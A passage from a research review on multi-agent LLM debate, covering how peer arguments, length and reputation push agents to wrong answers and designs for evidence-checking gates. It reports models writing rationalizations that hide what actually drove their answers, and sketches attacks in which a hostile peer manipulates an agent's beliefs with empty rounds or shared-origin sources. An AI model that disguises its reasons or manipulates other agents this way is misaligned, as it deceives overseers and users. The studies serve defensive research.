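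Since the peer in the second experiment was always wrong, the table doesn't show whether rationales help right answers as much as wrong ones. In other work, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) attributed 69% of a peer message's influence on Qwen3.5-9B, and 60% on Gemma-4-E4B, to its reasoning and the rest to the stated answer. Arguments also influence people. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), human judges rated wrong answers to multiple-choice questions as more plausible, on average, after reading an argument for them. In one setting, arguments against a correct answer lowered its rating by more than one point on the scale.

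### Length and repetition

A longer argument may be more persuasive because it contains better reasons or just because it is longer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects. They took MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly and prompted another model to argue for a wrong option by assuming it was true and explaining why it made sense.

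Some of the models could write a long chain of thought before composing their message, and the researchers tested the message with and without this text. Including it increased the share of readers that adopted the wrong answer by 21 points on average. Writing a chain of thought that readers couldn't see had no consistent effect. It made Gemini 2.5 Flash 8.7 points and Qwen3-32B 2.4 points less persuasive, and it made Hunyuan-7B 1.7 points more persuasive. The 21-point increase therefore seems to come from showing readers the reasoning rather than from a better final message.

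To find out what the visible reasoning contributed, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other text. Hunyuan-7B was the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B the reader. The replacements made of filler, random tokens or the repeated conclusion were exactly as long as the chain of thought they replaced, which averaged 362 tokens.

| Text in place of the chain of thought | Readers that adopted the wrong answer |
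|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The original chain of thought | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought on the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless filler raised adoption by 16.0 points, compared with 19.5 for the real chain of thought. Adoption rose from 47.0% with 20 tokens of filler to 67.8% with 1,000. Even a single restatement of the conclusion, surrounded by filler, persuaded about 73% of readers.

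The last row of the table shows that the reader responded to what the text said and not just to its length. Zhao and colleagues conclude that flawed or contradictory reasoning makes a message less persuasive. Another possible explanation is that Gemini, when told to defend a wrong answer, wrote thoughts that pointed towards the right one.

This replacement test used one pair of small models, and its prompt gave the reader little chance to evaluate anything because it required a single-letter reply with no explanation. Across the wider set of models, turning on the reader's thinking mode reduced adoption of the wrong answer by 3.4 points when the message left out the persuader's chain of thought and by 10.4 points when the message included it. On these MMLU questions, the researchers tested only persuasion away from correct answers, so the results don't show whether length and repetition help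 correct peers equally.

There is also evidence that explanations reveal errors to a reader that looks for the right signs. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), language models labelled passages of classroom conversation and explained each label. The explanations made it possible to detect wrong labels with an F1 score of about 0.83. F1 combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that get flagged, and a perfect score is 1. Explanations of correct labels more often referred to the transcript's wording and gave explicit causes, while those of wrong labels were longer and contained more hedging.

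A gate could use such signs, treating length as a warning instead of a point in an argument's favor. But these models were explaining labels they had chosen themselves, whereas Hao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues asked for wrong answers to be made convincing. Errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were also harder to distinguish from correct labels than errors by GPT-5 and o3. As wrong explanations come to read more like right ones, a gate that judges an argument by its style will accept more of them.

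### When the reader can check the argument itself

If an agent can test the steps of an argument, doing so is better than judging how the argument sounds. The gem problem from Du and colleagues is a simple example. A peer that argues for 595 gems can write 175 − 35 = 140, 2 × 140 = 280 and 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. The agent can redo all three steps using only the numbers in the question. A peer that argues for a different total has to make a false step or misread a quantity, and redoing the steps would reveal the error.

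A contradiction between an answer and the question can be even easier to check. In the microwave example from Abedini and colleagues, once the peer points to the question's condition about electricity, the reader only needs to know that microwaves are electrical.

How much this helps depends on the reader's skill. Suppose the reader rejects 70% of the plausible arguments that are wrong and 10% of those that are right. With the illustrative figures at the start of the section, it accepts 85.5 of the 95 right arguments and 24 of the 80 wrong ones, so an accepted argument has a 78% chance of being right. If it rejects only 30% of the wrong arguments, it accepts 56 of them, and the chance falls to 60%.

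One of the false rationales that Hao and colleagues published contains the material for its own refutation. The question concerns GARCH(1,1), a standard model of how the volatility of financial returns changes over time. In this model,

today's variance = constant + *a* × (yesterday's shock)² + *b* × yesterday's variance.

According to the rationale, the model captures leverage effects, the tendency of a fall in prices to increase later volatility more than an equally large rise. This contradicts the rationale's own correct statement that the variance depends on squared shocks. Shocks of −2 and +2 both have a square of 4, so they have the same effect on the variance. A reader can work this out and reject the argument without consulting any source, but one that judges only by how knowledgeable the paragraph sounds will probably accept it.

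Another of their rationales is much harder to test. A patient has tenderness over the sinuses, fluid behind the eardrum and enlarged tonsils, and the rationale is that problems in so many places suggest an immune disorder. The argument is internally consistent, so the reader has to know how often an ordinary infection produces the same combination of signs to see what is wrong with it. An agent that knew this would have less need of a peer's argument.

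The knight, knave and spy puzzles that Wu and colleagues used make arguments easier to check, because each puzzle contains everything needed to test them. After debate, the average agent's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four characters and from 22.7% to 44.9% on puzzles with eight. However, the study had no control condition without peers, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra work of going through the characters one at a time rather than from peers' arguments.

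Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of the arguments. Agents that followed the arguments it rated highly ended with the right answer more than 90% of the time. With most models, agents that did not follow them ended with the right answer less than 55% of the time. This fits the idea that agents benefit from arguments when they can recognise good ones. But DeepSeek-R1 may have given higher ratings to arguments for answers it considered correct, which would exaggerate the connection between following sound arguments and reaching the right answer.

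Even in these puzzles, weaker models often failed to use a correction. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that began in a wrong majority ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time. In one of the teams, agents using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time.

A skilled reader faces a different difficulty when the argument depends on a fact that the question doesn't supply. Suppose a peer writes that Titan is the largest moon because it is 5,150 km across and Ganymede is 4,880 km across. The peer compares the two numbers correctly, and the figure for Titan is right, but the figure for Ganymede is actually the diameter of the planet Mercury. Ganymede is about 5,270 km across. A reader that knows this will notice the error, but a copy of the same model may well have the same wrong figure and find no flaw in the argument. That copy needs a reliable source for the number, however carefully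 it reads.

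## Making the switching agent explain its change

A gate can also require the agent that wants to switch to write down its reason before the change counts. This can stop a bad switch if the agent discovers, while writing, that it has no good reason to change. If the agent has already settled on the peer's answer, though, the explanation will probably be a rationalization.

### Answers that came before the reasoning

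Batra and colleagues tested how much of an agent's change is already in place before it writes anything. They ran debates among three copies of a small open model on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety. A control without peers ran for the same number of rounds.

The researchers then took the responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted all of the agent's reasoning, and made the agent answer immediately. They compared this answer with the one it had originally reached. They left out questions with numerical answers because the method needs a fixed set of options.

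| Model | Early answer matched, debate | Early answer matched, no peers | Average difference on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 points |

The last column covers only questions on which agents changed their answers both with and without peers, so a different mix of questions can't explain the difference.

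About two thirds of Qwen's changes in debate were therefore predictable before the agent had written any reasoning. For the other third, and for about half of the changes by Llama and Gemma, the written reasoning may have mattered. The method also misses some matches. Even when the researchers kept all of the agent's reasoning, the forced answer matched only 86.8% of Llama's changes in debate.

Two further tests on Qwen replaced the agent's reasoning with other text. One used filler, a neutral sentence about working carefully, repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. The other used Qwen's own reasoning about a different question of the same type.

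| Text before the forced answer | Match in debate | Match without peers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 22.3% | 43.1 points |
| Filler | 62.9% | 15.6% | 47.3 points |
| Reasoning about another question | 52.6% | 48.0% | 4.6 points |

The filler left the gap in place, so the gap doesn't depend on how much text comes before the answer. The swapped reasoning almost closed it, and Batra and colleagues conclude that arbitrary text in the form of reasoning does not preserve the effect. But the gap narrowed mainly because the match rate without peers rose by 25.7 points. The rate in debate fell by only 12.8 points, and more than half of the changes still matched.

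One possible explanation is that a model forced to answer immediately tends to repeat its previous answer. Agents that kept their answer in the original run also gave it immediately in 97–99% of cases. In debate, the prompt also contains a peer's answer that the agent can give instead, while without peers the agent has to come up with an alternative itself. Irrelevant reasoning might weaken the tendency to repeat. If this explanation is right, part of the 43-point gap reflects which answers the agent could see rather than how firmly it had decided.

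### Whether an early answer is a decision

A model that has to answer will give an answer even if it is undecided. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) interrupted a small reasoning model every 64 tokens during a mathematics test and asked for its answer. On one problem, it answered 37 ten times in a row, but when they let it finish, it reached the correct answer, 46.

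They also interrupted two such models at the same points with two differently worded requests. The two requests produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. Separately, two annotators examined 134 cases in which repeated early answers agreed on a wrong value. The model had settled on that value in only 24.6% of them.

This weakens the evidence from Batra and colleagues but doesn't remove it. They counted an early answer only if it matched the later one, and on Qwen this happened nearly three times as often in debate as without peers. But they used a single wording and took the most probable option as the agent's answer, however small its lead. An agent that gives Titan a 40% chance, Ganymede 35% and Callisto 25% would count as having chosen Titan. The experiment therefore shows that the peer's answer was often already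 the most probable option, but not that the agent had settled on it.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) describes a related problem with probes, small programs that predict a model's answer from its internal activity. Just before a model mentioned a wrong candidate in its reasoning, one probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time, but another could identify the final answer only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. A successful probe may therefore be detecting the next word and not the conclusion. With another model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to predict than the next mention, even before the model had named any option.

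### Larger models and easier questions

Researchers knew before these debate experiments that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct option was always (A). The models then favored (A) on new questions, but explained their answers with other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

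Larger reasoning models also settle some answers early, depending on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, both probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, their predictions began near chance and improved as the model reasoned.

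On a recall question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed at about the point where R1 noticed that the question was about Python 3.

The probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses. In those responses, 2.0% of the steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realization or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. Such steps are a weak sign that the model was still working out its answer.

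This suggests that, for an evidence gate, an explanation is least informative about the decision on simple factual questions, such as which moon is largest. Results from Batra and colleagues are consistent with this. On Qwen, the early answer matched every debate change in a small category of factual questions, compared with 75–78% of changes on questions about ethical frameworks and moral trade-offs.

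However, models that commit to an answer early may not do so immediately. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that fewer than 4% of the answers that models eventually got right were available after the first step of reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that large reasoning models commit to an answer well before the end of their reasoning. These findings can both be true if the answer forms somewhere in the middle.

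The most direct evidence of rationalization comes from an experiment on tool use. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a reasoning model's internal activity whether it would call a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. They then altered that activity to push the model towards the opposite decision. This reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning instead of resisting it. Since the intervention caused these reversals, the researchers knew that the model's stated reasons were not the cause.

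*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, explained themselves much more faithfully than models without reasoning training. The test covered only MMLU questions with hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Such hints are similar to pressure from a peer, so a reasoning model might also admit more often that it followed a peer.

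### What moved the agent

An accurate explanation of a switch would include every influence on it. Batra and colleagues measured several of these influences by calculating the odds that an agent would choose a peer's answer over its own.

On Qwen, the peers' bare answers multiplied the odds by about 1.8, their reasoning without its final-answer line by 3.7, and their whole messages by 7.0. The 69% share attributed to reasoning comes from the logarithms of the first two factors, 1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31). It may be somewhat too high, because the answer can be inferred from the reasoning even without the last line. On Llama, the separate effects of the two parts added up to less than the effect of the whole message, and on Gemma they added up to more.

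In another experiment, the agent read one peer's argument and a description of that peer. The peer was described as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions.

| Model | Odds multiplied by, strong instead of poor record | Odds multiplied by, professor instead of ordinary person |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
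| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 6.7 | 2.2 |

The track record mattered more than the title in all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. An agent might switch partly because of the record but mention only the argument in its explanation, much as the models in the 2023 experiment left out the pattern of correct options. We don't know how often this happens, because the researchers recorded the agent's choice without asking it to explain.

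Agents also gave more weight to responses labelled as their own. When the researchers labelled a peer's response as the agent's own previous response, without changing the text, the odds of choosing its answer rose by a factor of 2.1 on Qwen, 3.0 on Llama and 3.7 on Gemma. Moving the response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. Requiring explanations could therefore make a wrong switch harder to reverse, because in the next round the agent will see its written defense of the switch as its own view.

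### A late explanation can still be correct

Suppose an agent comparing the sizes of two moons switches its answer from Titan to Ganymede because three peers said Ganymede was larger. It then writes that Ganymede is about 5,270 km across and Titan about 5,150 km. The diameters didn't cause the switch, but they are accurate and justify it. Suppose another agent switches to Titan because it believes a peer's false claim that Ganymede is 4,880 km across, and it gives that claim as its reason. Its explanation is faithful to why it switched, but its new answer is wrong.

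A gate meant to stop harmful adoption should therefore check whether the stated reason supports the answer, which matters more than whether that reason caused the switch. The experiment by Batra and colleagues is evidence that giving an explanation doesn't prove careful thought. It doesn't show that changes settled early are worse than others, because the match rates combine right and wrong changes.

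Explanations also help anyone who later audits the system. An auditor who sees just the answer "Titan" learns only that the agent was wrong. If the log also contains the figure 4,880 km, the auditor can look it up, find that it belongs to Mercury and trace which peer introduced it. The log is less reliable evidence of why the agent switched. To find out whether a peer's reputation caused the switch, the auditor would have to rerun the agent without the description of that peer.

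### What to ask for, and when

The agents in these debates wrote ordinary reasoning and did not have to justify a change, so a more specific requirement might work better. The prompt in *HCP-MAD* (2026) lets an agent change its answer only if it finds a specific error in its own reasoning. The agent writes out its check, marks its decision as KEEP or CHANGE and names the error, then gives its answer. *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses a looser prompt that requires only a short note on the most important agreement or disagreement that affects correctness, followed by the answer. An agent could meet this requirement by noting that its peers agree with each other.

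Both prompts put the reason before the answer, so the reason can affect the decision. The Free-MAD prompt, which also requires the agent to identify a specific error, is the closest design that has been tested separately. Its effect on accuracy was small and inconsistent.

Another agent could check the explanation before the change takes effect. Bao and colleagues used a similar check to analyze their debates, though not to block changes. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored each reply on whether it addressed a specific error in a peer's argument, whether its reasoning was independent of the consensus, and whether it added anything new. TrueMAD's replies scored higher on all three than those of ordinary debate. A check that blocks changes could require a minimum score on the first two, since an explanation that only cites the majority should fail both.

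Such a checker can make things worse. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that He and colleagues (2026) let a language model read the whole debate and overrule the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were right, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points. Only a cautious gate trained for the purpose made reversals safely. That test concerned the group's decision, but checking one agent's explanation would be much the same task. The checker may also rely more on the stated answer than on the steps, as *The Last Word Often Wins* found when a model read a finished chain of reasoning.

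A designer could avoid that shortcut by hiding the peer's answer at first. The agent would read the argument with its conclusion removed, write down whether it exposes an error, and only then see the peer's answer. Suppose the peer argues that Titan is the largest moon because it is wider than Mercury. With the name removed, the agent would read only that some moon is wider than Mercury, which is true of both Titan and Ganymede, so it would have no reason to switch to Titan.

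This order appears to be untested. In the nearest experiment, Batra and colleagues removed the final-answer lines, but they measured how much the reasoning swayed the agents, not whether it swayed them toward the correct answer. Hiding the answer also works only for some arguments. If the peer compares the diameters of Titan and Ganymede, the comparison reveals the answer even without the last line, and removing the names would destroy the argument.

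## Building a gate that checks evidence

In all the gates described so far, a language model judges the argument, but a model that can't solve the question may not recognise a good argument about it. The strictest gate uses ordinary software instead, which changes the agent's official answer only if the peer's evidence item passes its checks. The gate doesn't restrict what the agents write to each other.

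*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) describes such a design in detail. A contract here is a set of rules that the designer fixes before the agents exchange messages. The rules specify which evidence can change an answer, how large the change may be, and what happens when no evidence arrives. Because the rules are fixed in advance, nobody can later lower the standard of evidence to let a favoured answer through.

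### From a message to a new answer

Suppose an agent believes that Titan is the largest moon in the solar system. A peer answers Ganymede and attaches a page from an astronomy database. The message goes to a program called the router, which stores a probability for every possible answer. The most probable answer is the agent's official one. The router handles the message in six steps:

1. It turns the peer's answer into a statement that a source could confirm, here "Ganymede is the largest moon in the solar system".
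2. It collects the evidence items that came with the message.
3. It checks that each item is authentic and belongs to the current question.
4. It labels each valid item as supporting the statement, contradicting it or doing neither.
5. It compares the labelled items with the contract. If they satisfy a rule, it makes the change that the rule allows, and if not, it applies the fallback.
6. It logs the items, the decision and the new probabilities.

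Alqithami describes three types of evidence item: the output of a tool, a retrieved passage, and another model's judgement about whether a text supports a claim. Each item carries a digital signature, the time it was created and a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. The router can confirm a tool's output by running the tool again. It checks that a passage comes from a source on an approved list. It also checks which version of the model made a judgement, and on exactly which text.

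An authentic item of evidence may belong to a different question. For example, a passage that calls Titan Saturn's largest moon could have passed every check in a discussion of Saturn, and a peer might resend it in the debate about the whole solar system. To prevent this, the contract can tie each item to one question and give it an expiry date.

Each rule in the contract pairs a trigger, such as "at least one valid item contradicts the claim", with a permitted change. Several triggers can hold at once, so the contract ranks them and the router applies only the rule with the highest-ranked trigger that holds. In Alqithami's main example, which concerns a news report, a contradicting item outranks a supporting one. If five valid items supported the report and one contradicted it, the router would lower the report's probability without counting the other five. A trigger that compares the number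 of items on each side would avoid this problem.

Before making a change, the router must identify a witness, which is the set of valid items that permits the change. The witness can't be empty and must satisfy the trigger by itself. The router must also check the trigger against everything that arrived in that round. Suppose the trigger requires more supporting items than contradicting ones, and a message contains two that support the claim and three that contradict it. The trigger fails on all five items together, even though the two supporting items would satisfy it alone.

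The designer also has to decide whether the agent or the router calculates the new probability. If the agent did so and the router checked only the witness, the agent could cite one weak passage and raise the probability from 40% to 99%. Alqithami's standard design avoids this by having the router store the probabilities and do the calculation. Alternatively, the agent can calculate the change and attach a mathematical proof that it followed the rule.

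### A change with evidence and a round without it

Suppose Ganymede and Titan are the only possible answers, and the router starts with a probability of 0.40 for Ganymede and 0.60 for Titan. The official answer is therefore Titan. One of Alqithami's simulations uses the following rule for evidence:

log-odds now = log-odds at the start + log 4 × (supporting items − contradicting items).

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Adding log 4 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 4. Ganymede starts with odds of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. One valid supporting item raises the odds to 2.67, a probability of 2.67/3.67 = 0.73, and Ganymede becomes the official answer.

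A second independent item would raise the probability to 0.91, while a contradicting item would cancel the first and return it to 0.40. The rule counts only distinct items and always calculates from the starting odds, so a peer that sends the same page ten times has no more effect than one that sends it once.

If no valid item arrives, the router applies the fallback. Alqithami suggests a dilution, which moves every probability slightly towards an even split. With a dilution of 10%, the new probability of Ganymede is

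0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.41.

Titan falls from 0.60 to 0.59 and remains the official answer, no matter how long the peer's message is or how many peers send it.

The weight of log 4 is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the measure used earlier to compare plausible arguments with checks. Using this weight means assuming that a supporting item is four times as likely to turn up when the claim is true as when it is false. Alqithami chose the number for the simulation rather than estimating it from data. A designer would have to measure how often the validator accepts items for true claims and for false ones. If the real ratio were 1.2, one item should raise the probability of Ganymede only from 0.40 to 0.44, and the official answer should stay Titan.

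### Why the leading answer cannot change without evidence

The contract guarantees that the official answer stays the same in any round without a valid evidence item. If the fallback is dilution, the agent's confidence in that answer can't rise in such a round either.

Every trigger requires at least one valid item, so without one the router has to apply the fallback, a 10% dilution that multiplies the difference between any two probabilities by 0.9. In the example, Titan's lead over Ganymede shrinks from 0.20 to 0.18. After ten such rounds it is about 0.07, and it never reaches zero, so Ganymede can't overtake Titan. The proof doesn't depend on how a language model behaves, because the models don't control the probabilities.

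The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Every trigger really does require a valid evidence item.
- The fallback never changes which answer leads. (A dilution of 100% would fail, because it makes all answers equally likely.)
- The router follows the rules exactly, and no agent can alter the probabilities it stores.
- The list of possible answers is fixed. A router that let peers add new answers would need a separate rule for doing so.

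"Valid" also means only that the item passed the validator's checks. If a false item passes, the round counts as having evidence and the guarantee no longer applies.

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the answer is right. An agent that starts with Titan keeps Titan until evidence arrives. Alqithami illustrates this with simulated agents represented by numbers rather than language models. Twenty agents, each equally likely to lean towards the right or the wrong answer, exchanged views for ten rounds without evidence. Under a comparison rule, the agents averaged their neighbours' beliefs and then exaggerated the result. In 48.8% of 500 trials in which all the agents were connected, every agent ended at least 90% confident in the wrong answer. This never happened under the contract. However, the comparison rule exaggerated beliefs by design, and the contract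 did not make the agents more accurate, because each kept the answer it started with.

Dilution has a side effect that the guarantee doesn't cover. In the news example, the router applies each new item to the current, diluted probability. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a true report, and a misleading item divides the odds by 4. The odds fall from 9 to 2.25, and the agent is still 69% confident. But if three rounds of empty messages come first, dilution lowers its confidence to 79%, and the same item then lowers it to 49%, which changes the leading answer. A hostile peer could therefore weaken an agent's answer with empty messages before sending one misleading item. The rule in the moon example avoids this because it always calculates from the starting odds. A fallback that leaves the probabilities unchanged also avoids it.

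A contract can also let in social influence through its triggers. If a trigger accepts evidence only from one trusted peer, the same page will change the answer only when that peer sends it. To fully exclude the influence of reputation, tone and the number of peers, the triggers and the permitted changes must depend only on the valid items. Alqithami generated 2,000 pairs of messages that carried the same evidence but differed in sender, wording and stated confidence, and the router made identical changes for both messages in every pair. This confirms that the router ignores those differences as designed, but it doesn't show how the models themselves react to tone.

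Those reactions still matter outside the gate because the router controls the official answer, not the model's text. After reading its peers' responses, the model may write an argument for Ganymede while its official answer remains Titan. A system that passes the model's text straight to a user would bypass the gate.

The log links every change of the official answer to a witness, so an auditor can find the round in which an agent first went wrong and look at the items that permitted the change. If the change depended on the number of items on each side, the auditor also needs the items outside the witness to reproduce the calculation. Alqithami therefore recommends logging everything the router used, including rejected proposals and rounds in which only the fallback applied.

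Tests with language models are limited so far. On 3,000 cases from KAIROS, a benchmark of peer pressure, the official answers stayed the same when no valid evidence arrived, as the design requires. The published program accepts the results of whatever validator the designer connects to it, doesn't check digital signatures and keeps logs that an intruder could alter. The designer would need to fix all three weaknesses before using it with a hostile agent.

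### Tracing sources and limiting the size of a change

The log-odds rule treats different items as independent. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.40 to Titan being the largest moon, and three peers each attach a different web page that supports this claim. The odds rise by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the probability becomes 0.98. If all three pages copied one textbook from the 1970s, they should count as a single item, and the probability would be 0.73.

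The Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System, or EB-MAS, includes a check for this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. It processes each change in three stages:

- Propose: a language model extracts the claim and its evidence from the message and suggests how much the agent's belief should change.
- Verify: software checks signatures, senders and timestamps, and traces each source to its origin. Sources with a common origin count as one line of evidence.
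- Commit: the system accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for further checks or rejects it.

Where Alqithami's rule gives every item the same weight, EB-MAS limits a change according to the quality of the evidence:

largest change = scale × quality × (1 − uncertainty) × (1 − pressure).

Quality combines the evidence's support for the claim, the reliability and independence of its sources, and its consistency. Uncertainty is how unsure the agent is about the claim, and pressure is a score for urgency, appeals to authority, emotional language and unsupported repetition. All three are between 0 and 1.

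Suppose the scale is 1, the quality 0.8, the uncertainty 0.5 and the pressure 0.1. The largest allowed change is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the model proposes to raise a belief from 0.40 to 0.90, the system raises it only to 0.76. With a quality of 0.4, the limit would be 0.18 and the belief would rise to 0.58. If the quality is below a minimum, the system doesn't change the belief.

Two parts of this formula are questionable. First, high uncertainty lowers the limit, although an agent that knows little about a claim should usually be the easiest to move with good evidence. With an uncertainty of 0.9, the limit in the example drops from 0.36 to 0.07. Second, the pressure score makes the peer's tone count against its evidence. A sound calculation would have less effect in an urgent message than in a calm one, whereas under a contract that depends only on valid items, it would have the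 same effect in both.

EB-MAS also keeps a history of each belief so it can compare the total change with the total evidence. Without this history, a peer could greatly change an agent's belief through small steps that each stay within the limit.

Li and colleagues tested these checks over four rounds with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The attacks used several sources that shared one origin, repeated persuasion from one origin, a trusted source whose content gradually shifted, and beliefs that grew stronger than the evidence justified. The harmless updates, which included justified corrections, resembled the attacks in number of sources, apparent support and stated reliability.

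| Defence | Harmful updates saved | Harmless updates wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| List of approved origins | 24 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| Classifier trained on information about sources | 20 of 240 | 10 of 219 |
| EB-MAS without tracing and history checks | 74 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 of 240 | 0 of 219 |

With the tracing and history checks switched off, EB-MAS saved as many harmful updates as an agent with no defence, so the rest of the system apparently stopped nothing in this test. This is unsurprising because the attacks and harmless updates looked alike on the surface. Li and colleagues removed the two checks together, so we don't know how much each contributes. They also tested the kinds of attack the checks were designed to catch. The zeros are compatible with true rates of up to about 1.6% for harmful updates and 1.7% for harmless ones.

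In another test, a single model answered deceptive requests that combined text and images. Without a defence, 67.9% of 1,013 responses were unsafe. The fixed EB-MAS rule reduced this to 8.2% and wrongly blocked 2.5% of 1,013 harmless cases. A language model that made the decision alone reduced it to 3.7% but blocked 25.1% of the harmless cases. No peer was involved, so the test shows how well these methods filter deceptive content, not whether they prevent harmful adoption. EB-MAS also blocked all 400 attacks on an agent's choice of tools, as did a simple list of approved tools.

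### Controlling how far an argument moves an agent

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) also stores an agent's view outside the language model. It is meant to simulate how people deliberate about questions with no answer key, such as compulsory voting. The agent's stance runs from −1 (completely against) to +1 (completely in favour), and a researcher controls it with two settings. Evidence uptake, *u*, determines how strongly the agent responds to arguments in the debate. Prior anchoring, *a*, determines how strongly it holds to the arguments it started with.

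Each argument has a strength *s* between 0 and 1. It contributes log(1 + *s* × *a*) to the log-odds if the agent started with it and log(1 + *s* × *u*) if it came up later, with a minus sign if it opposes the proposal. The engine adds the contributions and converts the total *L* into a stance:

stance = 2 / (1 + e^(−*L*)) − 1.

For example, an agent starts with one argument for compulsory voting and then hears one against it. Both have a strength of 0.8, and *a* is 0.5. If *u* is 0.2, the total is log 1.4 − log 1.16 = 0.19, and the stance is +0.09, slightly in favour. If *u* is 1, the same two arguments give a total of log 1.4 − log 1.8 = −0.25 and a stance of −0.13, so the agent ends up against compulsory voting.

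The contract has similar controls. Its starting odds act as an anchor, and each item's weight determines the uptake. A single argument in the Belief Engine can at most double the odds, whereas one item in the moon example quadruples them.

The Belief Engine never checks whether an argument is true. Its strength score can come from a language model or from a classifier trained on people's ratings of argument quality. Yang and colleagues deliberately count anecdotes and rhetoric as evidence, since these influence real deliberation. A persuasive falsehood would therefore get a high score. When two arguments on the same side are nearly identical, the engine counts only the stronger one.

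The settings worked as intended in simulated debates with three models. Agents began strongly in favour of compulsory voting, at about +0.93, and faced 15 rounds of counterarguments. With GPT-4o-mini, the final stance was +0.81 when uptake was 0.2 and −0.49 when it was 1.0. With uptake held at 0.4, stronger anchoring moved the final stance from −0.37 to +0.80. Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B followed the same pattern.

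The models' texts also closely matched their stored stances. Another model rated the texts without knowing the assigned stances, and its ratings correlated with those stances at 0.96. A designer could use the same method to stop a gated agent from arguing against its official answer.

Yang and colleagues then ran 150 debates in which two agents started with stances of −0.75 and +0.75. The final gap averaged 0.53 with the Belief Engine, 1.12 with a prompt to reconsider, and 1.02 when the agents with that prompt could also retrieve earlier arguments. The engine brought the agents closer together, but we can't say whether this was an improvement on questions like these.

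The comparison with people gave a more modest result. The researchers gave the engine the arguments that 2,495 participants in online discussions had received and used it to predict each person's final opinion. The typical error was 0.466 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.489 for a prediction that nobody would change their mind. The improvement was larger for people who had moved in the direction of the arguments, with an error of 0.395 compared with 0.718 for the no-change prediction, but the researchers could identify this group only after seeing the final opinions.

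### What can serve as evidence

Both the contract and EB-MAS leave the hardest part to the validator, and what it can check depends on the task.

| Evidence item | Suitable task | What software can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | Questions about a given document | The words appear in the document | Whether they support the claim |
| Retrieved passage | Factual questions | The passage comes from an approved source, and a model finds that it supports the claim | Whether the model and the source are right |
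| Program and tests | Coding problems | The program runs and passes the tests | How it behaves on other inputs |
| Calculation | Word problems | The arithmetic is correct | Whether it answers the question |
| Formal proof | Mathematics and logic | Every step follows from the rules | Whether the formal statement matches the question |

#### Quotations

An exact quotation is the easiest evidence to check, because a program only has to search the source for the same words. The search should ignore differences in line breaks and quotation mark style, or it will reject accurate quotations.

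Chen, Niu and colleagues use such a check in ColMAD, a method from *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025). Two models discuss whether another model's response contains an error, and one of them, acting as judge, then reads the discussion and decides. One task is to check whether a mathematics problem meets a list of requirements. In ordinary competitive debates, the debaters sometimes misrepresented the requirements to win. ColMAD asks them to support their claims with quotations and checks whether these match the original text exactly.

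Chen and colleagues tested six pairs of models and scored them with F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding every error. ColMAD was the only form of debate that did better on average than the stronger model of each pair working alone. Competitive debate lost between 14 and 45 points on four of the six pairs. ColMAD's gain can't be credited to quotation checking alone, because its debaters are also told to cooperate, look for flaws in their own claims and state their confidence. The quotations inform the judge but do not stop a debater from changing its answer, so ColMAD is not itself an evidence gate.

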